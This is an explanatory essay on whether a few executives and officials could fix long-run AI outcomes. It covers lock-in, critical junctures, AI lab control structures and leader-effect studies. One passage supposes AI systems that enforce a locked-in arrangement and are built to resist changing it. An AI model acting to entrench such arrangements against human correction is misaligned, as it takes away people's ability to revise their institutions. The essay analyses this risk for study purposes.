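# How early institutional choices by a few decision-makers could fix the long-run outcomes of advanced AI

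## What the claim says and how it can be tested

In February 1946 the staff of General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the Allied occupation of Japan, drafted the country's new constitution. Japan has not amended it in the eighty years since its promulgation, according to Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026).

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think that a small number of officials, military leaders and technology executives now hold a comparable position. These people are deciding who controls advanced AI, what others may use it for and which rules bind its makers. A decision-maker here is a person whose own choice, made within an office or a company, settles a question for others. An institution is a lasting set of rules and offices that determines who may decide what, such as a constitution, a treaty, a company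 charter or a command procedure.

Much of the argument depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to hold an institution to its purposes for millions of years, but mostly sets aside how likely anyone is to try. It assumes progress on alignment (getting an AI system to reliably pursue the goals its makers intend), which it describes as an unsolved problem. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the philosopher William MacAskill puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three. In such an explosion, AI capability would rise rapidly because AI systems would do the research that improves AI. Many consequential choices would then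 probably fall within a few years of each other, leaving people less time to notice a bad one and undo it.

### Four links

Suppose someone says that a particular person's early choice determined, or strongly shifted, how things turned out in the long run. For that to be true, four things must all hold:

1. The decision-maker had discretion: law, rivals, colleagues and time left more than one option really open.
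2. Another person in the same position would have chosen differently.
3. The choice endures.
4. What endures matters for how the long run goes.

Evidence that one alternative decision-maker would have chosen differently doesn't show that every other would have. In 1946 a committee under the Japanese cabinet proposed its own constitution, which a Japanese scholar later described as "no more than a touching-up" of the old one, according to Country Studies, a series of reference handbooks. MacArthur rejected it. The committee's text shows that a Japanese drafter would have chosen differently, which is enough to support a claim about American influence. A claim about MacArthur's personal influence would also need evidence that another American general would have chosen differently.

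The links multiply. Take an invented example in which a minister decides who may give orders to a military AI system. Say there is a 0.5 chance that the minister had real discretion, a 0.5 chance that another minister would have decided otherwise, a 0.2 chance that the decision lasts, and a 0.5 chance that it matters for the long run if it does last. The chance that the whole claim is true of this decision is

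0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5%.

If a historian found documents that put the minister's discretion beyond doubt, the estimate would double to 5%. Even if discretion, difference and importance were all certain, it could not exceed 20%, because the decision has only a 20% chance of lasting. A vivid story about a powerful person at a decisive meeting is evidence of discretion, so it adds little support when the main doubt is whether the decision would last.

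Each number must be conditional. The chance that the decision lasts, for instance, must be estimated given that the minister had discretion and that a colleague would have acted otherwise. Using the average lifetime of all ministerial decisions could give a badly wrong answer. For example, a commander who can impose a text over everyone's objections has a great deal of discretion, but those same objections may make the text short-lived. A 2.5% chance is not negligible. Forty decisions like this one would produce one lasting, important effect on average, and if the stakes are large enough, even a single such decision deserves attention.

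Different evidence bears on each link. Archives and testimony can show which options people considered and rejected. Comparing similar cases helps in judging what another person would have done. Historians can measure how long constitutions, regimes and treaties survive, and use this to estimate a hazard rate, the chance per year that a surviving arrangement ends. The case for long-run importance rests on argument, because nobody has observed the long run of advanced AI. Sceptics who expect the effects of present actions to "wash out" over time are disputing the endurance link.

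Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios in which AI gradually erodes human control treat technology as the main driver and leave out conflict, mobilisation and choice. This criticism partly supports the claim that early choices matter, because if people decide whether and how to adopt a technology, they have more discretion than a deterministic account allows. But the same social forces can redirect or reverse a trajectory, which makes it harder for any one early choice to last.

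### Path dependence and lock-in

A process is path dependent if where it ends up depends on what happened early in it. The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the example of an island where cars arrive all at about the same time and there is no rule about which side of the road to use. The more drivers keep to one side, the more reason the others have to do the same, so once either side gets far enough ahead, everyone ends up using it. Which side that is may depend on a few early chance events. A marble in a bowl is not path dependent, because it settles at the bottom wherever it starts.

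Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before it. On the island, it happens when one side gets far enough ahead. Finnveden and colleagues give a similar definition, in which a feature of the future becomes locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before and much less afterwards. They define uncertainty by the odds a hyper-informed observer would give, one who had watched millions of similar civilisations but still could not predict the weather or the DNA of people not yet born. A historian's discovery therefore doesn't count as lock-in, because it only reduces ordinary ignorance.

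Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, a book on risks to humanity's future, describes civilisation "getting locked into a bad set of futures". Finnveden and colleagues quote his definition of lock-in, in which key aspects of the future become "almost impossible to change". MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), would rather avoid the term "lock-in". He uses "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily have failed to occur, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably change how good the future is in expectation.

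The three definitions give the same answer in many cases, and all of them count human extinction as lock-in. They give different answers for a ruler with unchallenged power who could restore elections tomorrow but never will. The ruler can change things and the subjects cannot, so a definition based on ability gives no answer unless it specifies whose ability counts. The problem is harder if AI systems enforce the arrangement and their makers designed them to dislike changing it, because it is unclear whether such systems have the option of changing it. Finnveden and colleagues reject Ord's definition because of cases like this, and MacAskill regards rulers who could change course but won't as one of the central cases "lock-in" should cover.

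I would not make too much of the gap between them and Ord, though.

 

*What is lock in*, an essay that compares definitions, lists the kinds of unrecoverable dystopia that Ord distinguishes. One is a "desired dystopia", whose inhabitants misguidedly want the world they have. Only their own wishes stop them from leaving it. So Ord clearly has such cases in mind, even if the wording about ability fits them badly.

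Another of MacAskill's examples is whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after someone builds AI that far exceeds human ability and does what its makers intend. The dominant country's system of government might change so much over the following centuries that no particular arrangement persists. Its rise to dominance could still rule out many futures that were likely beforehand, which is enough to meet Finnveden and colleagues' criterion.

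They admit that their definition does not distinguish a rash leader who imposes a personal vision for all time from a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, since both reduce uncertainty. Ord's definition does distinguish them, because the thoughtful society can still change course.

MacAskill's version also covers early choices that have lasting effects without making any outcome irreversible. Suppose a treaty permanently raises the chance of a good long-run outcome from 50% to 60%. Either outcome could still happen, and entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, falls only from 1 bit to about 0.97. Hardly anyone would call that lock-in, and a search confined to irreversible outcomes would miss it, but the effect is lasting, and large if much is at stake. MacAskill also points out that "notable" and "significantly" set no exact threshold,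 so lock-in amounts to a large degree of predictable path dependence.

### Critical junctures

*The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines a critical juncture, a term from political science, as a relatively short period with a "substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest". During such a period, the usual economic, cultural and organisational constraints loosen, powerful people have more options than normal, and their choices constrain those who come later. The period must be short relative to what follows, so a decade might qualify if the outcome comes a century later, but not if it comes the next year.

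A juncture is always critical for a particular institution. A crisis that remakes a country's political parties may leave its courts unchanged, so anyone who calls the present a critical juncture for AI has to say which institution they mean.

Capoccia and Kelemen also object to applying Arthur's island example directly to politics, because it leaves out power. In practice, governments often decided which side of the road people drove on. Paris introduced a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread the French standard across much of Europe.

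The definition does not require change. If several options were open and the people in charge ended up restoring the old arrangement, their choices mattered just as much as if they had overturned it. Historians who study only cases of change will overlook these near misses and misjudge which decisions make the difference. For this reason, Capoccia's own work on European democracies between the world wars includes those that survived their crises.

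To compare junctures, the two authors propose a score:

(P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₂ / T₁)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₁ is the length of the juncture, and T₂ is the time from its end to the outcome. A decision that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.6 scores 0.33 on the part before the multiplication sign, and one that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95 scores about 0.05. The logarithm keeps very old events from scoring highest merely because they are old. Using the *lowest* probability allows the score to include near misses. If a constitution's chance of survival drops from 0.9 to 0.4 in a crisis and recovers to 0.95, the score reflects the rise from 0.4. The formula is meant as an aid to thinking rather than a calculation for historians to carry out, which seems right given how rough the probabilities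 are.

The examples are more useful than the formula. According to the historian Henry Turner, about a dozen people in Germany determined in January 1933 whether Hitler would become chancellor. Full democracy could no longer be restored, but a military regime was still possible. These people had real discretion within a narrow range, and their choices that month led to a regime that lasted twelve years.

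The European case bears on whether someone else would have done the same. Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome let national courts refer questions of European law to the European Court of Justice. A low-level German customs official suggested the article, and governments did not foresee its effects. It started a long process that gave the treaties something like the force of a constitution. The court's famous rulings of 1963 and 1964 pushed in the same direction, but Capoccia and Kelemen rate them as much less critical. The court had a standing motive to extend European law and a steady flow of cases, so it might well have made the same rulings later. The official therefore probably made more difference than the judges did, which also suggests that long-run influence need not be deliberate.

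Judgements like these depend on counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened otherwise. Capoccia and Kelemen recommend a "minimal-rewrite rule", which is to consider options that the people involved had and narrowly rejected, and to avoid comparisons in which cause and effect lie so far apart that other things could not plausibly have stayed equal. Claims about the very long run need such comparisons, so the second half of the rule is a serious problem for them. The best available substitute is to test shorter periods and ask what carries an effect from one to the next. Researchers commonly use the idea more loosely. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* points out that when they call an event a critical juncture, it is often hard to know what they mean.

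### Office-holders, rules and values

Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in most important century lock in*, uses "lock-in" for a situation in which key things about society, such as who is in power or which ideologies dominate, stay in place indefinitely. One of these things can last while others change. A ruler may stay in office for forty years but change policy completely. A rule may outlive everyone who wrote it, as Japan's constitution has, and values may survive after both the ruler and the rules are gone, if the successors share them.

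Rules also require a distinction between the text and what people do under it. Article 9 of the Japanese constitution bars Japan from ever maintaining war potential, yet Japan has Self-Defense Forces. *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era* (Sakaiya, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which 78% of respondents considered those forces constitutional. In a 2026 survey, 43% favoured continuing to rely on interpretation to work around the article, 38% wanted to amend it, and 12% wanted strict adherence. The wording has lasted eighty years partly because people found ways to work around it, so its survival overstates how much of the original choice is still in force.

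MacAskill thinks the persistence of values matters much more than the persistence of a particular individual or regime. Finnveden and colleagues define "global value lock-in" as a point after which every powerful actor holds values from a much smaller set than was possible before and is very unlikely to adopt others. One kind of persistence can lead to another. MacAskill describes a group that at first only secures its power and later starts to lock in specific laws.

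Values are also the hardest of these to track. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States helped liberal values survive for over 250 years in "modified but recognisable form" by writing them into the Constitution. Historians can date an amendment or a ruler's fall, but they could agree on every fact of those 250 years and still disagree about whether the founders would recognise the result.

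## Who is making the decisions about advanced AI in 2026

How much discretion people have over advanced AI depends on who could stop or replace them. Five American companies build many of the most capable models: OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google, Meta, and xAI (now owned by Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX). Each company decides for itself whether to train a model, when to release it and who may use it. Congress has not passed a law that broadly regulates the development or use of AI, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

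Two of Anthropic's choices illustrate this freedom. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the company limited access to Mythos Preview, a model particularly strong at cybersecurity, and chose not to develop image and video generators to save computing power for research and safety. Google and OpenAI have released image generators, which suggests that the choice depended at least partly on who was in charge.

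### Who can replace the head of each company

A company's shareholders elect its board of directors, which normally appoints and dismisses the chief executive. Control therefore depends on a person's share of the votes, which can be much larger than their share of the company.

Musk has the most secure position of the five heads. SpaceX acquired xAI's parent company in February 2026 and went public in June. SpaceX's filing for the offering, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes two main classes of share. Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten votes each, and their holders elect a majority of the board. In June, Fortune (2026) put Musk's share of the votes after the offering at about 82.4%.

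Only SpaceX's Class B shareholders can remove Elon Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and he controls their vote. A group of investors objected in a letter, covered by Fortune (2026) in May, that he could lose his job only by voting against himself. Musk had asked for less control at Tesla, his car company, where in 2024 he wanted about 25% of the votes, which he called "not so much that I can't be overturned", according to *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026).

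Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but controls 60% of the votes, according to the same article, so he too can choose the board that decides whether he stays. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also has shares with extra votes, but its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, doesn't hold them. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the votes between them, so Pichai is much easier to replace than Zuckerberg.

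OpenAI has no controlling founder. A reorganisation in October 2025 made its business a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had no block of votes like Musk's or Zuckerberg's after the reorganisation, so the board has real power to dismiss him.

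Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has the most complicated arrangement. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Through a company named Founder LLC, its seven co-founders hold a single "Class F" share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and the public's shares carry the rest. Each founder gets one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four founders who agree can therefore outvote all other shareholders combined, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can't do so alone.

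However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs it, and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, is a member. The founders and the public vote on the other three seats, two of which go to Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president.

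NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees could not dismiss Amodei as chief executive themselves. They would have to persuade the four directors they had elected, or replace those directors with others who agreed. The founders might still be able to stop them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust, but only if they have the support of employees, who hold a class of share that votes only on certain limited matters. If that reading is right, it would be a serious weakness in the trust, because the staff largely admire the founders.

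The founders' extra votes begin to expire once no more than two of the seven, or their successors, remain in Founder LLC. A founder can leave the LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or losing the position for cause. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which slows any takeover of the board. thezvi expects the founders to run the company until well after they themselves expect AI to transform the world. If so, the succession rules matter much less than who holds the votes now.

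SpaceX raised $85.7 billion and Anthropic $81.3 billion in their stock-market listings, but neither listing gave the public any real control. Both are "controlled companies" under Nasdaq's rules, a status that exempts them from some requirements for independent directors. Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors. It also warns buyers in its prospectus that it may make decisions against their financial interests. The listings did make these arrangements much easier to examine, because the companies had to publish them.

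### The White House and the rules for developers

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The executives were Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

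The accord is one page long. It describes four layers of control that each company should have:

- technical controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor

The accord is not legally binding. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States notes that the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, the former official argues, because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a promise. The word "will" appears only where the companies promise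 to meet regularly and set standards. They can also choose their own auditors. The accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

The accord has no offices or penalties, so it falls well short of an institution in the sense used here, although Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Its main long-run importance may come from a provision that its measures could later become law or regulation. In that case, the standards the companies agree on at their meetings could become the first draft of those rules.

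Those meetings also matter because competition law can forbid rivals to coordinate. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026), an article in Tech Policy Press, reports that by the time of the signing, Trump had threatened AI companies with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development. It also reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, had quietly opened an investigation into possible harms to consumers from AI. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the signing and made the investigation public the next morning.

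Austin thinks the accord looks like a soft waiver of competition law, because it gives federal approval to regular meetings on safety. But the administration can withdraw that approval at any time, and could still prosecute companies that agree to slow down. This gives it control over developers without a new rule, since a company that wants to coordinate with its rivals has to guess what a few officials will tolerate.

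OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that nobody in government would oversee the new body the way the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the brokers' authority.

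On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". The other leading members are Ferguson, the personnel director Scott Kupor, and Emil Michael, the defence department's head of research and engineering. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do. Counted from the announcement, that makes the report due around 1 February 2027.

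Clayton's office has less power than its name suggests. His task is to coordinate the government's work on AI and recommend what role the government should play, but nothing in that remit lets him license a model or forbid its release. The group is considering how the government could use its existing powers to respond better to AI incidents. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission and has no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The Senate confirmed him as intelligence chief in July, before Trump gave him the AI role.

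His influence will probably come from advising Trump. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and he has rejected a pause, arguing that other countries are still developing AI. Trump has also argued that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage.

The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. The agreement does not require either government to limit anything, so Trump and Xi Jinping still make the decisions that matter. Each has an incentive to wait for the other to act first. Clayton's argument would be much weaker if China accepted limits that the United States could verify.

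### The defence department and Anthropic

Military use requires agreement between a company and the government, and in 2026 Anthropic and the defence department failed to agree. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the two clashed over the terms. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth sanctioned Anthropic under two different supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

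AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, published by an investment site, includes a timeline that says a federal court in northern California ruled on 27 August that the department's supply-chain designation was unlawful retaliation. The timeline lists the case as terminated, which means the district court had finished with it but does not rule out an appeal. Hegseth had used two laws, and the timeline mentions only one designation, so the ruling may not have covered all of his actions.

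The dispute involved three decisions, held by different people. Anthropic's leaders decide the terms on which they will supply their models, and the department decides whether to buy on those terms. Hegseth also claimed the power to punish the company. The judge took away only this last power, which was a partial victory for Anthropic because the government still doesn't have to sign a contract.

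Anthropic's decision held for its own models, but it may not limit what the military does with AI, because the department can go to another supplier. If a competitor offers a similar model without the limits, Amodei's choice changes which company gets the contract and may change little else. His choice would matter much more if all capable suppliers insisted on the same limits, or if Anthropic's models were clearly better than the alternatives.

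The sanctions were already public when Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing at the start of June, so at least twelve weeks passed before this judgment. A company with Anthropic's cash could afford a court case of that length, but a small supplier might have given in.

### What the heads think about who should decide

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", urging the industry worldwide to slow down so that safety research could catch up. He thought that even an extra year or two spent advancing alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", as quoted by Obsolete, a publication critical of the AI companies.

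He was more specific in a CBS interview that month. Asked whether he would give the technology up to the government, he said he would, to "the right combination of governments". He worried that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. He then qualified his answer, saying he didn't know about handing the technology over but favoured some kind of oversight or joint governance by elected governments, which he expected to take years.

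But Amodei has also written that AI powerful enough to resemble a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as next year. If both estimates are right, companies will make the most important decisions before any joint governance exists. In February he suggested that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic trains its models to follow, but he thought legislation was too slow for this today. Slow legislation is a good reason to keep detailed rules out of statutes, but a much weaker reason to leave companies to decide whether to proceed at all.

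*Obsolete* argues that a democratic process would have to begin with whether to build AI that can replace human labour, and that nobody has put that question to the public. When critics accused Amodei in November of wanting people to surrender decisions to AI, he denied it and repeated that legitimate democratic processes should govern the technology. *Obsolete* asked him whether the public would choose to build such AI, but he had not replied when the article appeared.

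It is also unclear whether Amodei would slow down without the others. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators regardless of what other companies do, but the rest of the plan depends on the whole industry taking part. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei made a stronger promise on the day of the listing, to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment and not to give in to business or political pressure. These statements are compatible if "as long as is necessary" means only that Anthropic will finish its own safety checks, but not if it means slowing down enough for competitors to overtake it.

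Altman has put more weight on the freedom of users. Austin quotes him as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and "people having the agency". A company with this view will give its customers more choices. But Altman and his colleagues still decide how much harm is acceptable, and the people harmed may not be the company's customers.

David Sacks, who held the informal post of AI czar before Clayton, supported the idea of slowing down but denied that companies needed help to do it. He told their leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He is probably right about a single company, which can train its next model later. Coordination is harder, because an agreement between competitors could lead the FTC to intervene, and Trump had threatened to use the government's powers against a slowdown.

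### Is the circle too small?

Austin argues that a handful of executives and officials are making decisions about a dangerous technology in private meetings, and that both money and politics push them to go faster. She thinks any legitimate system must be representative, transparent and accountable. She cites polls in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction, and 86% would support independent safety standards even if these slowed development.

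Polls like these are decent evidence that other people would choose differently, but weaker evidence of what a more representative body would do. A respondent can support a pause without weighing its drawbacks for the economy or for competition with China, while a legislature would have to weigh both. Still, there is a large gap between 86% support for independent standards and a voluntary page with no penalties.

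Sharma and Monalisa, two researchers, write in the Indian Express that governments increasingly exercise their authority through private systems. Palantir, for example, sells software used in defence, intelligence, immigration and policing. Voters who can remove a government can't remove the company whose software it depends on.

They describe a race in which a company may recognise that it is moving too fast and still conclude that it can't slow down, because a competitor won't. Musk, for example, can ignore his shareholders, but he has no control over how fast Google moves. If this account is correct, the heads of these companies have less discretion than their voting power suggests, and replacing one of them would change little.

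People who think the group of decision-makers is not so small can point to outside constraints. These constraints are real but differ greatly in strength.

Some state legislatures, including California's, have passed measures on AI, and KUNR mentions requirements to be transparent about its use. Such requirements make a company's decisions easier to criticise, but the company still makes them.

Courts have been a stronger check on these decision-makers. The August ruling against the defence department is the clearest case of an outsider overturning one of their decisions. But it protected a company from an official and gave no one a say over the company. A coalition of advocacy groups is trying to change that with a lawsuit alleging that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm.

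Investors tried and failed to constrain Musk with their letter. They could also have refused to buy shares that carried so little control, but Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range it had set earlier in November. Meta has shown where pressure may work better. It resisted shareholder activists over children's safety for years, but in August it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the same subject.

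Staff can resign and speak publicly. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years working on model training there and at OpenAI, and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Current Anthropic researchers publicly repeated parts of his warning, which made it harder to dismiss. A single resignation removes one dissenter from the company, but a threat by many employees to leave together would put more pressure on it, because it can't train models without them.

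### How many people hold each decision

The number of decision-makers needed depends on whether the decision is to go ahead or to stop. The table gives the smallest group that can do each under the arrangements described above.

| Decision | Enough to go ahead | Enough to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Train or release a model | One: the head of the company | One for that company's model; at least five heads for the technology |
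| Give someone access to a model | One: the head of the company | One for that model, but rivals may offer another |
| Put a company's model to military use | Two: the company's head and the defence secretary | Either of them |
| Pass a federal law that binds developers | About 280: 218 representatives, 60 senators and the president | 41 senators, or usually the president |
| Make an agreement between the United States and China | Two: the presidents | Either of them |

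The figure of 60 senators is the number normally needed to end debate in the Senate. The entries of one in the table assume that the head's colleagues go along. To allow for colleagues who might not, the count should include everyone with a formal say in replacing the head. This adds nobody at Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies, two people at Google (Page and Brin), and about sixteen at Anthropic (six other co-founders, five trustees and five directors who are not founders). If OpenAI's board adds another seven or so, the total for the five companies is about thirty.

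There are eight people on the government side: Trump, Wiles, Hegseth, Clayton, the three other leading members of Clayton's group, and Xi. That brings the total to roughly forty. The count leaves out judges, legislators, senior researchers and the heads of Chinese AI companies, any of whom may matter a great deal in a particular case, and it includes some trustees and directors who may never use their powers.

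The number of heads seems to matter less than whether the decision is to release a model or to withhold it. Any one of the five can release a dangerous model even if the other four would not, but preventing its release requires all five, and every capable developer abroad, to refuse. An individual therefore has much more influence over when such a model is first released than over whether it is ever released.

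## When one decision-maker changes the outcome

Income per person in China grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9% a year after his death in 1976. The change of leader may not explain the whole difference, because voters, parties and armies choose and remove leaders in response to events. The economist Benjamin Jones points out in an encyclopedia entry, *National Leadership and Economic Growth*, that coups are less likely when growth is good and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election during recessions. A bad economy can therefore bring in a new leader, who gets the credit when the economy recovers by itself.

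### Leaders who died in office

Economic conditions can themselves cause a change of leader, which makes it hard to isolate a leader's effect. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, got around this problem by studying leaders who died in office. They collected data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded the 28 assassinations, because a murder may be a response to events, and also the deaths with too little data or too close to an earlier one. That left 57 deaths from illness or accident, whose timing was close to random.

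For each death they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death itself. Growth jumps around anyway, so they needed to know whether it changed more around these deaths than chance would produce. If leaders make no difference, the change has a variance of 2σ²/T, where σ² is the variance of yearly growth in that country and T is the number of years on each side. Their statistic J compares the actual changes with this benchmark:

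J = average of (growth after − growth before)² / (2σ²/T)

J should be about 1 if leaders don't matter. It came out at 1.312, so the changes varied 31% more than chance would explain. From this they could estimate θ, the effect of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average. Yearly growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 0.06. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, then

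θ = √((J − 1) × σ² / T) = √(0.312 × 0.06² / 5) ≈ 0.015,

or about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. An economy that grows 1.5 points faster for ten years ends up about 16% richer.

Growth was about as likely to improve after a leader's death as to get worse, which makes sense if some successors are better and others worse. As a check, Jones and Olken pretended that each death had happened five or six years earlier, and the effect disappeared.

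The effect came from autocracies, where a leader one standard deviation better raised growth by 2.1 percentage points a year. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies, but so few leaders died in office there that they could easily have missed a modest one. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest where there were no political parties or no legislature. This fits the idea that individuals matter when little constrains them, but doesn't prove it, because autocracies also differ in how leaders come to power and how hard they are to remove. Jones and Olken found no average leader effect in the poorest countries. They speculate that rulers of failing states have little to work with, which suggests that even an unconstrained leader needs an organisation that can carry out orders.

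The test compares a leader with the actual successor, which also matters for AI. If a ruling party always picks the same kind of person, growth won't change when a leader dies, however much power the office carries. A positive result is therefore evidence of both discretion and difference, the first two links in the chain, but a null result could mean that either is missing.

### Assassinations that failed

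In November 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall about 13 minutes before a bomb went off. Bad weather had stopped him from flying back to Berlin, so he had gone early to catch a train. In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken (2007) treated near misses like this one as a natural experiment. They searched newspaper archives for attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004 and found 298. In 251 of these, the attacker fired the gun or set off the bomb, and 59 leaders died.

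Assassination attempts are more common in times of crisis, so comparing countries with and without them would be misleading. But once an assassin has fired a shot, luck largely determines whether the leader dies. Before the attack, countries whose leaders died had similar rates of democracy and war to countries whose leaders survived, and the leaders themselves were similar in age and time in office.

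This study addresses lasting institutional change more directly than the first. A move to democracy within a year was 13 percentage points more likely after a successful attack on an autocrat than after a failed one. The gap was 19 points after ten years and much smaller after twenty. Even so, changes of leader between 11 and 20 years after a successful attack were 21 points more likely to follow legal procedures. Killing a democratic leader had no detectable effect on institutions.

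Part of the gap could come from the survivors, since an autocrat who survives an assassination attempt may crack down on the opposition. A further analysis by Jones and Olken suggests that most of the gap comes from the leaders' deaths, but they consider that analysis more speculative.

Whether an assassination attempt kills an autocrat can evidently change a country's institutions for a decade or more. However, the institutions that changed were the autocrats' own. If a regime is much more likely to end when its ruler dies, the ruler had great influence while alive but little control over what came next. Decisions made with wide discretion may therefore be less likely to last, so the fact that nobody can overrule a decision-maker is poor evidence that their decisions will endure.

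The results for war are less clear. Killing a leader had no detectable effect on whether new wars began. There was some evidence that it made small conflicts worse and ended large ones sooner, but only from a few cases.

### How much is luck

Evidence that leaders matter in general doesn't identify which ones do. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate how much each national leader since 1950 contributed to economic growth, borrowing from research that rates schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores. Of the 650 leaders with at least three years in office and complete data, only about 45 had an effect on growth that the study could distinguish from zero.

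Average growth during a leader's time in office is almost useless as a measure of the leader's effect on growth. In simulations, it gave worse estimates than assuming that every leader had no effect. A better method divides growth above expectations by about six, so if a country grows three percentage points faster than expected under a leader, the best guess is that the leader contributed about half a point. Seretse Khama of Botswana, who is celebrated, topped the list of leaders with significant positive effects, but many others on the list were surprises. Autocrats did not dominate it. Their quality varied more than that of democratic leaders, but growth in their countries was also more erratic, which made each leader's contribution harder to identify.

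*Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) shows how easily luck can be mistaken for leadership. Berry and Fowler measured how much of the variation in an outcome matched who was in office. They then repeatedly shuffled the leaders within each country, city or company, keeping each person's term the same length, and measured again each time. The shuffled leaders' apparent effect must come from chance or from trends that would have happened anyway, apart from any real leader effect it still contains. In large American cities, the real mayors appeared to explain 60.8% of the variation in employment, and shuffled mayors appeared to explain 60.6%.

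In this test, national leaders explained 27.5% of the variation in growth between 1876 and 2010. Shuffled leaders explained 24.4% on average, and only 3 of 1,000 shuffles explained more than the real order. After calibrating this gap with simulations, Berry and Fowler attribute about 24% of the variation in growth within countries to leaders. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 points of growth a year, almost exactly the same as the estimate from deaths in office.

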